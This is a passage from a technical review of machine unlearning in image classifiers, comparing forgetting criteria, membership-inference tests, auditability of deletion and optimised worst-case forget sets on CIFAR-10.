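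CT (Convolution Transpose) is the clearest example. As Cadet and colleagues describe it, CT transposes the weights in the network's convolutional layers, which disrupts what they have learned, and then trains on the retain set. It never uses the forget set, so the size of the forget set's gradients can't affect it. If CT fails on low-loss images, there must be another reason, perhaps that training on the retain set restores the network's ability to recognise them.

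SSD poses a different problem for the hypothesis. It uses squared gradients to estimate how much each weight matters to the forget set. If the gradients of the lowest-loss images were all negligible, SSD should shrink almost no weights and leave the model nearly unchanged. Yet in the benchmark it lowered the model's test accuracy by about ten points. A poorly chosen threshold could explain this, as could a small group of weights used mainly for the selected images, but the hypothesis predicts neither.

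SCRUB fits the hypothesis better, although its slow start may have nothing to do with low loss. At the first step, the model's outputs are identical to its frozen teacher's, so the gradient of the divergence between them is zero for every image, typical or not.

The 23 methods do not include plain gradient ascent, which would be the most direct test. The benchmark classifies Unrolling and Amnesiac as "gradient ascent", and Amnesiac is one of the methods whose forget accuracy was not higher on the lowest-loss set than on random data. Li, Shen and colleagues include plain ascent in their main comparison, but on random forget sets. It left forget accuracy at 99.03%, much as in Fan and colleagues' experiments, so a similar result on low-loss images would not show that low loss caused it.

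### Damage that can pass for unlearning

Li and colleagues name SSD and Masked Small Gradients (MSG) as the best methods on the lowest-loss set, but both lose about ten points of test accuracy. MSG came second in the 2023 unlearning competition. It combines gradients from descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set, resets the weights where the combined gradient is smallest, and then trains on the retain set.

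A loss of ten points makes the forgetting results hard to interpret. The original model only has to get 69 more of the 1,000 images wrong to match the retrained model's forget accuracy, and a network that has become worse at recognising everything might do that without unlearning anything in particular. But a damaged network probably gets typical images wrong last, so the damage may account for only part of the change.

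The images ranked 1,001 to 2,000 by loss would make a useful control, because they are almost as easy as the forget set but stay in the training data. A method that makes the model equally worse on both groups has damaged the model in general. If the model gets worse only on the forget set, the method has targeted that set, and the size of the effect can then be compared with that of retraining.

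Hyperparameter settings might account for some of the damage. Cadet and colleagues argue that default settings can make methods look worse than they are. They compared 18 methods on random forget sets, trying 300 configurations of each and then testing the best on models from ten different initialisations. MSG tied for first on both main criteria, closeness to the retrained model's accuracies and resistance to membership inference. CT tied for first on resistance to membership inference and came third on closeness in accuracy.

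Tuning the hyperparameters made a large difference even for fine-tuning, which barely improves on doing nothing at the settings many papers use. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the original model classified 98% of the forget set correctly. Fine-tuning with tuned hyperparameters lowered this to 55%, the same as the retrained model, and test accuracy was only one point below the retrained model's.

Two things limit how much these results favor the methods in the worst-case test. First, Cadet and colleagues tuned each method to match the retrained model's accuracies, but a user who had that model would not need to unlearn anything. The results are therefore closer to the best that a method can do than to what a user would get. Second, tuning did not always prevent damage. On CIFAR-100, tuned MSG had 38% accuracy on both the forget set and the test set, 17 points below the retrained model in each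 case. The membership attack still had only 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, because the model did equally badly on the forgotten images and the test images.

Plain gradient ascent did badly even after tuning. On CIFAR-100 it left the model with 34% accuracy on the retain set and 24% on the test set. Cadet and colleagues add up each model's relative deviations from the retrained model's three accuracies, and this total was 1.61 for gradient ascent, against 0.71 for MSG and 0.85 for the original model. By this measure, leaving the model alone was much better than tuned gradient ascent and not much worse than tuned MSG. The images in this study were chosen at random, not for low loss.

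The benchmark result on low-loss images may therefore have at least two causes. Some methods may do poorly on any forget set with the settings used, and low-loss images may add some further difficulty. Separating these causes would require tuning each method on random data, then measuring how much worse it does on the lowest-loss set, comparing it with the original model on both sets.

### A second experiment with the same rule

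Li, Shen and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 forget sets chosen by the original model's loss, with similar results. They call the highest-loss tenth of the images "easy" and a set of the lowest-loss images "hard", and report that unlearning methods performed significantly worse on the hard set. Within a forget set, the images that the model still classified correctly after unlearning had lower original losses, on average, than those it got wrong.

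This second finding depends on an unusual definition of success. An image counts as forgotten only if the model's prediction becomes wrong, so retraining from scratch fails on 94.5% of a random forget set. Unsurprisingly, the images whose predictions flipped had higher losses. The model's predictions for them were less confident to begin with, so almost any change to the weights, even one unrelated to unlearning, would flip them first.

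Their proposed remedy, LoReUn, gives low-loss images more weight during unlearning. Each image's weight is proportional to

$$e^{-\ell/\tau},$$

where $\ell$ is its loss and $\tau$ is a temperature that sets how strongly the weights differ. One version uses the original model's losses throughout, and another recalculates them as unlearning proceeds.

Giving extra weight to low-loss images helped a little on random CIFAR-10 forget sets. The average gap to retraining fell from 1.39 to 1.27 points for random labels with the recalculated weights, from 1.29 to 1.05 for a method that combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and from 4.17 to 4.10 for plain ascent. If low loss were the main obstacle, the extra weight should have helped a lot.

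The improvement may also have another cause. The methods based on ascent worked best with $\tau = 10$. At that temperature, an image with a loss of 0.001 has a relative weight of 0.9999, and one with a loss of 2.3, about what a random guess would give, still has 0.79. The original model's losses are nearly all close to zero, so the weights barely differ between training images at the start. They differ more once ascent has raised some losses. An image whose loss has reached 10 has a weight of 0.37. The recalculated version therefore works partly by limiting further ascent on images whose loss the method has already raised too far, which would be useful whether or not low-loss images are hard to unlearn.

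## What counts as forgetting an example that any model gets right

Researchers who disagree about whether low-loss images are hard to unlearn often mean different things by unlearning. LoReUn counts an image as forgotten once the model gets it wrong, yet a model retrained without a random forget set still gets most of the images in that set right. Forgetting has three main criteria, and a model can pass one and fail another. Below, $f_u$ is the unlearned model, $f_r$ the retrained model and $S$ the forget set.

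Under the wrong-answer criterion, the unlearned model must misclassify every example in the forget set:

$$\arg\max_c\, p_{f_u}(c \mid x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in S.$$

Anyone can check this without training a second model, which is probably part of its appeal.

The average criterion compares the unlearned model with the retrained one over the whole forget set. For some small tolerance $\tau$,

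$$\left|\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \ell(f_u; x, y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \ell(f_r; x, y)\right| \le \tau.$$

Most papers use accuracy instead of loss, and make the same comparison on the retain and test sets. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* combines four such comparisons by subtracting each accuracy gap from 1 and multiplying the results, so a perfect match scores 1.

The per-example criterion applies to each example separately, and to the model's probabilities as well as its answer. For every $x$ in the forget set and every set $R$ of possible outputs,

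$$\Pr[f_u(x) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[f_r(x) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models swapped. The probabilities are over the randomness in training and unlearning. This is the formal definition of unlearning applied only to the model's outputs on the forget set. A method that satisfies the formal definition therefore satisfies this criterion too, but a method could satisfy this criterion and still leave the model different elsewhere.

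Matching the retrained model's average accuracy on the forget set is much easier than matching its prediction on each example. Suppose a forget set has 50 typical photographs and 50 mislabelled ones. The retrained model gives the recorded label only for the typical ones, so its forget accuracy is 50%. An unlearned model that gets every typical photograph wrong and still reproduces every wrong label also scores 50%, although its predictions differ from the retrained model's on all 100 photographs.

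### A photograph with near-duplicates and a mislabelled one

One deletion request might be for an ordinary photograph of a frog that has twenty near-duplicates in the retain set. Another might be for a photograph of a cat labelled "truck", with nothing similar in the retain set.

| Criterion | Frog: retrained model | Frog: do-nothing baseline | Mislabelled cat: retrained model | Mislabelled cat: do-nothing baseline |
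|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Average | Passes | Nearly passes | Passes | Fails |
| Per-example | Passes | May fail | Passes | Fails |

The retrained model predicts "frog" because it has learned from the twenty near-duplicates. To satisfy the wrong-answer criterion, an unlearning method would have to make the model worse at recognising frogs like this one, even though nobody requested that. For the cat, the wrong-answer criterion and retraining happen to give the same result, since a model that never saw the wrong label will predict "cat".

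Whether the unchanged model passes the per-example criterion on the frog depends on small differences in confidence. Say its loss is 0.0001, and retrained models have a loss of about 0.001. These are probabilities of 99.99% and 99.9% for "frog", so the answer is the same and the average loss barely changes. But membership tests usually use the score

$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the recorded label. This is the margin $m$ defined earlier, and it stretches out the differences near 100%. The unchanged model's score is 9.2 and the retrained models' average is 6.9.

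How much a gap of 2.3 reveals depends on how much the score varies from one training run to another. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, the best possible test tells the two kinds of model apart about 99% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, it is right about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These numbers are invented, and with twenty near-duplicates the real gap could easily be much smaller. If it is close to zero, the unchanged model already passes and there is nothing to unlearn.

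Forgetting too much also fails the per-example criterion. Retrained models might give the cat a 1% probability of being a truck, which is a score of −4.6. If gradient ascent continues until the loss reaches 23, the score is −23, far outside the range of retrained models' scores.

So the choice of criterion can reverse the ranking of forget sets. Typical images are the hardest to forget under the wrong-answer criterion, because even a model retrained without them classifies them correctly. They are among the easiest under the average criterion, because the original model is already close to the target.

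### Comparing a model with others that never saw the example

To apply the per-example criterion, a tester has to know how confident models normally are about that particular photograph. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, estimate this with reference models. They train many models on random subsets of similar data, so that some have seen the photograph and some haven't, and record each model's score $s$ on it. They then fit one normal distribution to the scores of the models that saw it and another to the rest. For a new model with score $s$, the test computes

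$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})},$$

and a ratio above 1 favours the conclusion that the model trained on the photograph. This is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA.

The older method uses one loss threshold for every image and classifies everything below it as training data. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a ResNet that had trained on half of CIFAR-10 and reached 92% test accuracy. The threshold classified 60% of all images correctly. Among the 1% with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, it classified only 48% correctly. It correctly classified all of the 1% with the highest losses as images the model had not trained on.

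The 48% figure means that about half of the images with the very lowest losses were ones the model had never seen, so a very low loss is almost no evidence that the model trained on an image. The retrained model's membership score in Li and colleagues' benchmark showed the same problem.

Several later papers try to account for an image's difficulty with less computation. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) adjusts each membership score for how hard the example is to classify. This raised the area under the curve (AUC), a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1, by up to 0.10. But the adjusted score can still fail on easy examples. According to *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), easy training examples and hard unseen ones may both have low adjusted scores, so the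 paper combines the adjusted and unadjusted scores.

Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, avoid training reference models. They measure the model's confidence on similar images that it did not train on, and use this to estimate how confident it would have been about the target if it had not trained on that either. These neighbours have to be close to the target but not too close, because training on an image also raises the model's confidence in near-copies of it. The frog's twenty near-duplicates would be useless as neighbours because the model trained on them too. They also flipped the labels of all 500 target images to increase memorisation, so their results apply to cases like the mislabelled cat but tell us little about correctly labelled images like the frog.

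### From average tests to per-example tests

In 2024, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues adapted LiRA to unlearning in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. Their version, U-LiRA, compares models that trained on an image and then unlearned it with models that never trained on it. The researchers trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per model, which produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. Every forget set had 200 images from a single class.

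Without unlearning, both U-LiRA and the basic attack that Kurmanji and colleagues use were right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB, or after fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero (known as $\ell_1$-sparse), the basic attack fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the basic attack's, so the unlearning methods had seemed more successful partly because the basic attack is weak. But the two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, which suggests that the basic attack, which takes less compute, is still useful for comparing them.

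The 78% starting point partly results from how Hayes and colleagues trained their models. They used half the data and no random crops or flips, and the models reached only 73% test accuracy. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio of test loss to training loss. A model that generalises better would probably reveal less about its training data, before and after unlearning.

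The averages also hid large differences between images. Every method made some forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning. NegGrad+ also made nearly 70% of the images in the retain set easier to identify, perhaps because it trains on them further.

Hayes and colleagues suspect that a single stopping point can't suit every example, because examples are unlearned at different speeds. In an experiment on 100 random strings that a language model had memorised, they stopped using each string in the unlearning updates once its probability had fallen to the average among models not trained on it. Many strings' probabilities kept falling anyway, because unlearning the other strings also lowered them. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

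### Results for easy and hard examples

Hayes and colleagues chose their forget sets at random within a class. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) selected images by difficulty. They ran LiRA on ordinary models and picked 600 "vulnerable" CIFAR-10 images, for which the attack worked well, and 600 "protected" ones, for which models gave similar outputs whether or not they had trained on the image. They then put images from both groups in the same forget sets and attacked each group separately.

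| Method | Attack accuracy, protected (%) | Attack accuracy, vulnerable (%) | Detected at 1% false alarms, protected (%) | Detected at 1% false alarms, vulnerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 48.5 | 53.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| SCRUB | 50.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 54.2 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 51.6 | 72.4 | 1.6 | 18.5 |

The last two columns give the share of unlearned images that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of the unseen ones. Random guessing would identify 1%.

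Naderloui and colleagues selected the protected images because membership attacks don't work on them, so the attack would have been close to 50% accurate even without unlearning. The protected results therefore show mainly that unlearning didn't make these images much easier to identify, not that the methods unlearned them well. With at most 600 images per group, differences of two or three percentage points could also be due to chance.

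The vulnerable images were harder to unlearn when the forget set also contained protected ones. With SCRUB, the attack was 54.5% accurate when the forget set contained only vulnerable images and 68.3% accurate when it contained both kinds. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the gradients of both kinds produces updates too weak for the vulnerable images, but they leave the question open. The result suggests that how hard an image is to unlearn depends partly on the rest of the forget set.

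Naderloui and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of "models that never saw it." Their privacy test compares a model that unlearned the image with one that never trained on it but used the same procedure to unlearn other images. Their efficacy test compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. Averaged over ten runs, attack accuracy against $\ell_1$-sparse was 54.4% on the privacy test, a good result, and 81.1% on the efficacy test, a poor one. The procedure seems to change the model's outputs whether or not it ever trained on the image, so an attacker can easily tell the model from a retrained one but learns little about whose data it used.

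This can happen with typical images too. Naderloui and colleagues show a protected image for which the privacy test detects little leakage, but the efficacy test easily separates unlearned from retrained models. Unlearning such an image meets a person's need for privacy but fails the per-example criterion defined above.

Averages can also hide damage to the retain set. After unlearning, the CIFAR-10 models still classified 94–98% of the retain set correctly, not far below the retrained model's 99.8%. On the vulnerable images in the retain set, their accuracy averaged only 64.7%, against 96.2% for the retrained model.

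### How much influence an example had

Membership tests look for traces of an example in a model's outputs. Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, instead estimate how much the example could have affected the weights during training. They measure the difference between two distributions of models, $\mu$ and $\nu$, with the Rényi divergence,

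$$D_\alpha(\mu \,\|\, \nu) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \nu}\left[\left(\frac{\mu(w)}{\nu(w)}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

which is 0 when the distributions are identical. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the models that are much likelier under $\mu$ than under $\nu$.

If $\mu$ comes from training on all the data and $\nu$ from training without example $x$, the divergence is at most $P(x, \alpha)$, the per-instance privacy loss. This loss is a sum over training steps, and a step's term is larger when the example's gradient is larger. An example whose gradients stay small can't have moved the weights much, so there is little to remove. The bound applies to training that adds random noise at each step. Under further assumptions, the number of noisy fine-tuning steps that suffice to unlearn one example grows with the logarithm of its privacy loss.

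Two examples with the same training loss can have very different privacy losses. The network learns the frog early in training but fits the cat's wrong label late, so the cat's gradients should stay large for longer and give it a much higher privacy loss.

Sepahvand and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by privacy loss, formed five forget sets of 1,000 images each, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the retain set. The higher a set's average privacy loss, the longer the model took to come within 5% of the retrained model on forget accuracy or a membership score. The pattern held with and without added noise. For sets with higher privacy loss, the original model was also further from the retrained model before fine-tuning, as measured by the rise in loss along a straight line between the two models' weights. This measure doesn't depend on accuracy.

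Some of this result follows from how time is measured. A forget set needs no unlearning if the original model is already within 5% of the retrained one, which is most likely for typical images. Such images do need less work by the average criterion, so the result isn't wrong, but it doesn't show how quickly a method removes whatever small trace those images left in the model.

The theory is also weaker for groups of examples, because the bound covers removing only one. Sepahvand and colleagues tried the available bounds for whole forget sets, but these didn't distinguish between sets that took different amounts of work to unlearn in practice. As with memorisation scores, low values for individual examples don't guarantee that removing all of them together would change little.

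### Why the weights can't prove deletion

Suppose a company says it has deleted somebody's photograph from its model. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can verify this from the model's weights, or even from a complete log of how the weights changed during training.

Different data can produce the same weights. Suppose a log records the weights before and after each training step, along with the batch of examples used. For every step that used the photograph, a dishonest company could search for a batch of only retained examples that would have changed the weights in almost exactly the same way. It could then put that batch in the log and leave the weights alone. The log would describe a plausible training run without the photograph, even though that run never happened. Thudi and colleagues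 call this forging.

Large batches make forging easier. A training step follows the average of the batch's gradients, and averages of many examples vary less. If single-example updates have total variance $\sigma^2$, the probability that the update from a batch of $b$ examples is at least $\varepsilon$ from the mean update is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

When the batch size $b$ is large enough, most batches produce nearly the same update, and a company can search for one that matches. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps differed from the real ones by about 0.000001. Even when they drew from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below 0.0001.

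The frog would be easier to forge than the cat. Thudi and colleagues prove that if two examples are similar enough, and the update changes smoothly with the example, one can replace the other in the log within the permitted error. The company can therefore replace the frog with one of its twenty near-duplicates, without a large batch or a search. The mislabelled cat has no such substitute, so the company would need a large batch to dilute its effect. This follows from the theory, but the experiments used randomly chosen images, so they don't show how much difference typicality makes in practice.

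The model's outputs also give an auditor more evidence about the cat than about the frog. If the model confidently classifies the cat as a truck, and models trained without that example never do, the auditor has strong evidence that the company kept the example. But the model would confidently classify the frog as a frog whether or not the company had deleted it. Typical examples therefore make deletion harder to audit, though failing to delete them also changes the model least.

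Thudi and colleagues conclude that approximate unlearning is ill-defined when it is defined by closeness to a retrained model's weights, because a company could then unlearn by doing nothing. This is a good objection to treating one set of weights as proof, but it is weaker against the formal definition given earlier, which compares how often a fixed training procedure produces each kind of model. A company that picks its batches to imitate a deleted photograph isn't following that procedure, even if its final weights are ones the procedure could have produced. But only someone who can inspect the process could detect this, so Thudi and colleagues are right that an audit has to cover both the algorithm and how the company ran it. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a company proves cryptographically what it computed.

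Another response is to test for statistical independence, which an auditor can do without knowing the retrained model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes this as "marginal unlearning" and proves that passing the test, together with a limit on the loss of usefulness, implies approximate unlearning in the usual sense.

### Deletion requests, copyright claims and harmful abilities

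The right criterion depends on why someone wants the example removed. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing the effect of training data from suppressing certain outputs, and argue that neither can substitute for the other.

When someone asks for their photograph to be deleted because they never consented to its use, Bogen and colleagues think that retraining without it might be enough, even if the model can still make inferences about that person from other people's data. On this view, it is acceptable for a model to keep recognising the frog. The per-example criterion fits this kind of request best, because the person also has an interest in nobody finding out that their photograph was in the training data.

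Deciding what a removal request covers is difficult, and no unlearning algorithm can do it. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's images should extend to family photographs, or to pictures with the person in the background. If the twenty near-duplicates show the same person, perhaps all twenty-one photographs belong in the forget set, and the retrained model may then get them wrong. If they show other people, they stay in the training set, and the retrained model still gets the removed photograph right.

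Retraining may not be enough for a person who is worried about what the model reveals. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without someone's records that can still produce their health status, by combining what it learned from similar people with an address and other details in a user's prompt. The model meets the per-example criterion, but its output is just as intrusive as if it had been trained on those records.

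Copyright claims often concern outputs as well. An image generator can infringe by producing something "substantially similar" to a protected work, even if that exact work was not in its training data. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, can still generate a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some of those images are personal photographs that include him.

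Bogen and colleagues call it "tempting but incorrect" for a company accused of copying to defend itself by retraining without the artist's work and showing that the new model produces the same output. Copies and derivative works may remain in the training data, just as retraining without one photograph of the frog measures the effect of that photograph given the other twenty. An artist who shows that the output changed has a somewhat better argument, but it isn't conclusive, because two models trained on the same data can also produce different outputs.

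For a harmful ability, such as helping someone make a dangerous virus, the wrong-answer criterion is much closer to what people want. The model should fail even if a retrained one would succeed, but it should fail on all questions that require the ability, not only those in a particular document. Bogen and colleagues point out that removal works on discrete pieces of training data and can't target a general pattern the model has learned from many of them. If one paper is removed but twenty others explain the same technique, the retrained model meets the formal definition and is about as dangerous as before.

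### Whether retraining should be the standard

The best argument for using the retrained model as the standard is that it gives the right target for each example, so nobody has to decide in advance what forgetting should look like. A model trained without an example is guaranteed not to be influenced by it, and can give a correct answer for the frog and a "wrong" one for the cat. Comparing against the retrained model also penalizes a general loss of accuracy, whereas a model that has stopped working altogether gets a perfect score under the wrong-answer criterion.

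A common objection is that the standard is circular, because a company that could afford to retrain wouldn't need to unlearn. This is a serious problem for anyone deciding when to stop unlearning a real model, but less so for researchers, who test methods on models small enough to retrain. They do need to retrain several models, though, to see how much the models' confidence in the frog varies by chance.

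A stronger objection is that an unlearned model can differ from a retrained one in ways unrelated to the forget set, as the results for $\ell_1$-sparse suggest. Naderloui and colleagues separate these differences from traces of the example by comparing the unlearned model with models that went through the same procedure but never trained on the example. This comparison shouldn't entirely replace retraining, because a procedure that turns every model into the same useless one would pass it. The unlearned model must also stay close to the retrained one on other data.

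Worst-case forgetting concerns the influence of listed examples, so the best available reference is a model retrained without them. By this standard, a low-loss photograph is hard to unlearn only if the original model's outputs on it differ reliably from those of retrained models and the unlearning method fails to remove the difference. Retraining without a list of examples is the wrong standard when the goal is to suppress copyrighted or dangerous outputs.

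## Finding the hardest forget set by optimisation

The term "worst-case forget set" comes from *Challenging Forgets*, which appeared a year before Li and colleagues' benchmark. There it means a set that an optimiser finds by unlearning some candidate examples, checking which ones the unlearned model still predicts well, and adjusting the candidates. The researchers wanted a test that didn't depend on a random draw and that showed how badly a method could do.

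### An inner and an outer problem

The inner problem is to unlearn the current candidates. The outer problem is to choose candidates on which the unlearned model will still have a low loss.

Let $v_i$ be 1 if training example $i$ is in the forget set and 0 if it isn't, with $\sum_i v_i = k$. The inner problem is

$$w_u(v) = \arg\min_w \sum_i \left[(1 - v_i)\,\ell(w; x_i, y_i) - v_i\,\ell(w; x_i, y_i)\right],$$

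which combines descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set, as NegGrad+ does. The outer problem is

$$\min_v \; \sum_i v_i\,\ell(w_u(v); x_i, y_i) + \gamma \sum_i v_i^2.$$

The first sum is the unlearned model's total loss on the forget set. The second is a small penalty ($\gamma = 0.0001$) that helps stabilise the search. *Challenging Forgets* also says the penalty encourages sparsity, but when the $v_i$ have a fixed sum, a squared penalty favours equal values, though it has little effect with $\gamma$ this small.

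The inner problem has no solution because the loss on the forget set can increase without limit. In practice, the "unlearned model" is the model at the point where inner training stops.

There are too many possible sets of 5,000 images out of 50,000 to try them all, so the method lets each $v_i$ take any value between 0 and 1 to allow gradient descent. After optimising these values, it selects the $k$ examples with the largest ones as the forget set.

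### How the search runs

The outer problem's gradient with respect to $v_i$ has three terms:

$$\ell(w_u; x_i, y_i) + 2\gamma v_i + \left(\frac{dw_u}{dv_i}\right)^{\top} \sum_j v_j \nabla \ell(w_u; x_j, y_j).$$

The third contains the implicit gradient, $dw_u/dv_i$, which measures how the unlearned model would change if example $i$ moved slightly towards the forget set. Calculating it normally means differentiating through a whole training run, which takes a lot of compute for a neural network.

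*Challenging Forgets* avoids this by using signSGD for the inner training:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the inner loss. Every weight moves the same distance, $\eta$, and the gradient determines only the direction. A tiny change in $v_i$ changes the slopes slightly but almost never reverses one, so training ends at exactly the same weights. The implicit gradient is therefore zero, and the third term disappears.

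The choice of examples can still affect the model. Moving a whole image from the retain set to the forget set can reverse many of the signs. The search accounts for this only by training a new model in the next round.

Each round has four steps:

1. Starting from random weights, train a model for ten epochs with signSGD, lowering its loss on the retain set and raising it on the candidates.
2. Measure the model's loss on every training image.
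3. Reduce each $v_i$ by 0.001 times the sum of that image's loss and $2\gamma v_i$.
4. Shift all the values by the same constant and clip them to lie between 0 and 1, choosing the constant so that they again add up to $k$. This is the projection in "projected gradient descent".

The search typically converges within 20 rounds, or 200 epochs of inner training. Retraining a model in the same experiments takes 182 epochs, so finding the set takes about as much training as retraining once.

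The search starts from random zeros and ones. With a step size of 0.001, it replaces a candidate with an outsider only if their losses differ by roughly 1,000 in total over the 20 rounds, so at the stated settings it relies on gradient ascent to push the losses of unsuitable candidates very high.

### A repeated lowest-loss choice

Without the implicit gradient, an example's gradient is its loss under the current unlearned model, plus at most 0.0002 from the penalty. Each round therefore moves the forget set towards the examples with the lowest loss. If every round used the original model instead of the unlearned one, the search would move towards the lowest-loss forget set that Li and colleagues use.

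Using an unlearned model matters most for examples that the original model has memorised. The cat mislabelled "truck" had a loss of 0.001 under the original model, so the lowest-loss rule could select it. In the optimiser's inner training, ascent raises the loss on that label, and training on the ordinary cats in the retain set also pushes the prediction away from "truck". The loss ends up high, so the photograph drops out of the forget set. For an ordinary frog, ascent on the one photograph works against descent on thousands of similar ones, so its loss can stay low.

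The search also tests the candidates as a group. If all ten of the nearly identical car photographs described earlier are candidates, the inner model has no copies to learn from, so their losses should rise.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The optimised sets met the outer problem's objective. A ResNet-18 retrained without a random 10% of CIFAR-10 misclassified 5.28% of the removed images, or about 264 out of 5,000. When retrained without an optimised 10%, it misclassified none of the removed images in any of ten trials. A membership attacker judged 12.86% of the removed images unseen for the random sets and none for the optimised sets. Results were similar when the forget set was 1%, 5% or 20% of the data.

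*Challenging Forgets* treats low error and a low share of images judged unseen as signs that a set is hard to unlearn. If unlearning is judged by whether the model misclassifies the forgotten images, the sets it finds are the hardest possible, since even a retrained model classifies every image correctly. The paper suggests that this result is a reason to reconsider whether retraining should define exact unlearning. But the result shows only that the rest of the data is enough to classify these images.

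The same experiments give each method's average gap from retraining across the usual four scores. The do-nothing baseline in the table is estimated as before, but using a test accuracy of 94.4% for the original model.

| Method | Random 10% | Optimised 10% | Random 1% | Optimised 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing baseline (estimated) | 4.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.00 | 1.37 | 3.67 | 4.36 |
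| EU-k | 4.04 | 3.28 | 4.07 | 1.73 |
| CF-k | 4.36 | 0.08 | 4.87 | 0.24 |
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 2.31 | 1.72 | 1.66 | 3.62 |
| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Random labels | 4.38 | 24.88 | 8.33 | 21.36 |
| Boundary expanding | 4.28 | 34.70 | 4.72 | 8.83 |
| Boundary shrinking | 6.84 | 37.22 | 4.72 | 8.14 |
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 | 2.54 | 18.41 |

CF-k fine-tunes only the last $k$ layers, and EU-k resets those layers before training them again. Here $k$ was 1, so CF-k barely changed the model. CF-k's gap fell from 4.36 to 0.08 because the original model already met the new target.

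Fine-tuning's gap of 1.37 on the optimised 10% comes almost entirely from losing 2.4 points of retain accuracy and 3.1 points of test accuracy. The fine-tuned model matched the retrained one on forget accuracy and was 0.02 points away on the attack.

General damage also explains the two exceptions at 1%, where the gaps for fine-tuning and $\ell_1$-sparse grew. After fine-tuning, the model had only 85.5% test accuracy but still classified 99.9% of the forget set correctly. This supports the earlier suspicion that typical images are the last ones a damaged network misclassifies.

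SCRUB does better on optimised sets mostly because its results are more stable. On random sets its forget-set error averaged 12.4% with a standard deviation of 19.8 points, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. On optimised sets its error was 0.01% with almost no variation. That stability didn't hold in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which uses the same kind of optimised set. There SCRUB reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set to 15.5%.

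The relabelling methods moved much further from retraining. SalUn's model still classified 99% of the optimised 10% correctly, but the attacker judged 96.4% of those images unseen, compared with none for the retrained model. This difference accounts for nearly all of SalUn's gap from retraining. Relabelling forces the model to respond differently to images that the rest of the data supports, but here its responses should have changed hardly at all. The boundary methods also damaged the model, leaving retain accuracy at about 80%.

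*Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* found the same division between methods. The retrained model, fine-tuning and NegGrad+ all had 0.0% error on the optimised set, while SalUn had 13.0% and random labels had 21.3%. The paper also uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a list of plausible classes, calibrated to include the correct class at a chosen rate. For the retrained model, the list contained only the correct class for every forgotten image. The average list had four classes after SalUn and nearly seven after random labels.

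### The easiest sets, and sets chosen with other methods

Reversing the outer objective finds the images whose loss rises most easily. *Challenging Forgets* calls these the "easiest-case" sets, and the retrained model misclassified 43.2% of the images in them. Yet every method that doesn't relabel matched the retrained model less closely on these sets than on the "worst-case" sets. Fine-tuning's average gap was 9.10 on the easiest-case sets and 1.37 on the worst-case sets, while CF-k's was 27.24 and 0.08.

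The researchers conclude that current methods can't accurately forget even the easiest data. The larger gaps also reflect how much there was to remove. On the easiest set, doing nothing would leave an average gap to retraining of about 28 points, so fine-tuning closed about two-thirds of it. The optimised worst-case set had almost no gap to close. The sets are called "easy" and "worst-case" according to how readily a model gets their images wrong, but these methods end up further from retraining on the easy set.

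The optimiser's choice of forget set seems to depend more on the images than on a weakness of any one method. When a set was chosen using one network design, a different design retrained without that set also had unusually low error on it. This held across ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19. When the optimiser used random labels as its inner method, the retrained model's error on the chosen set was 0.02%, again close to zero.

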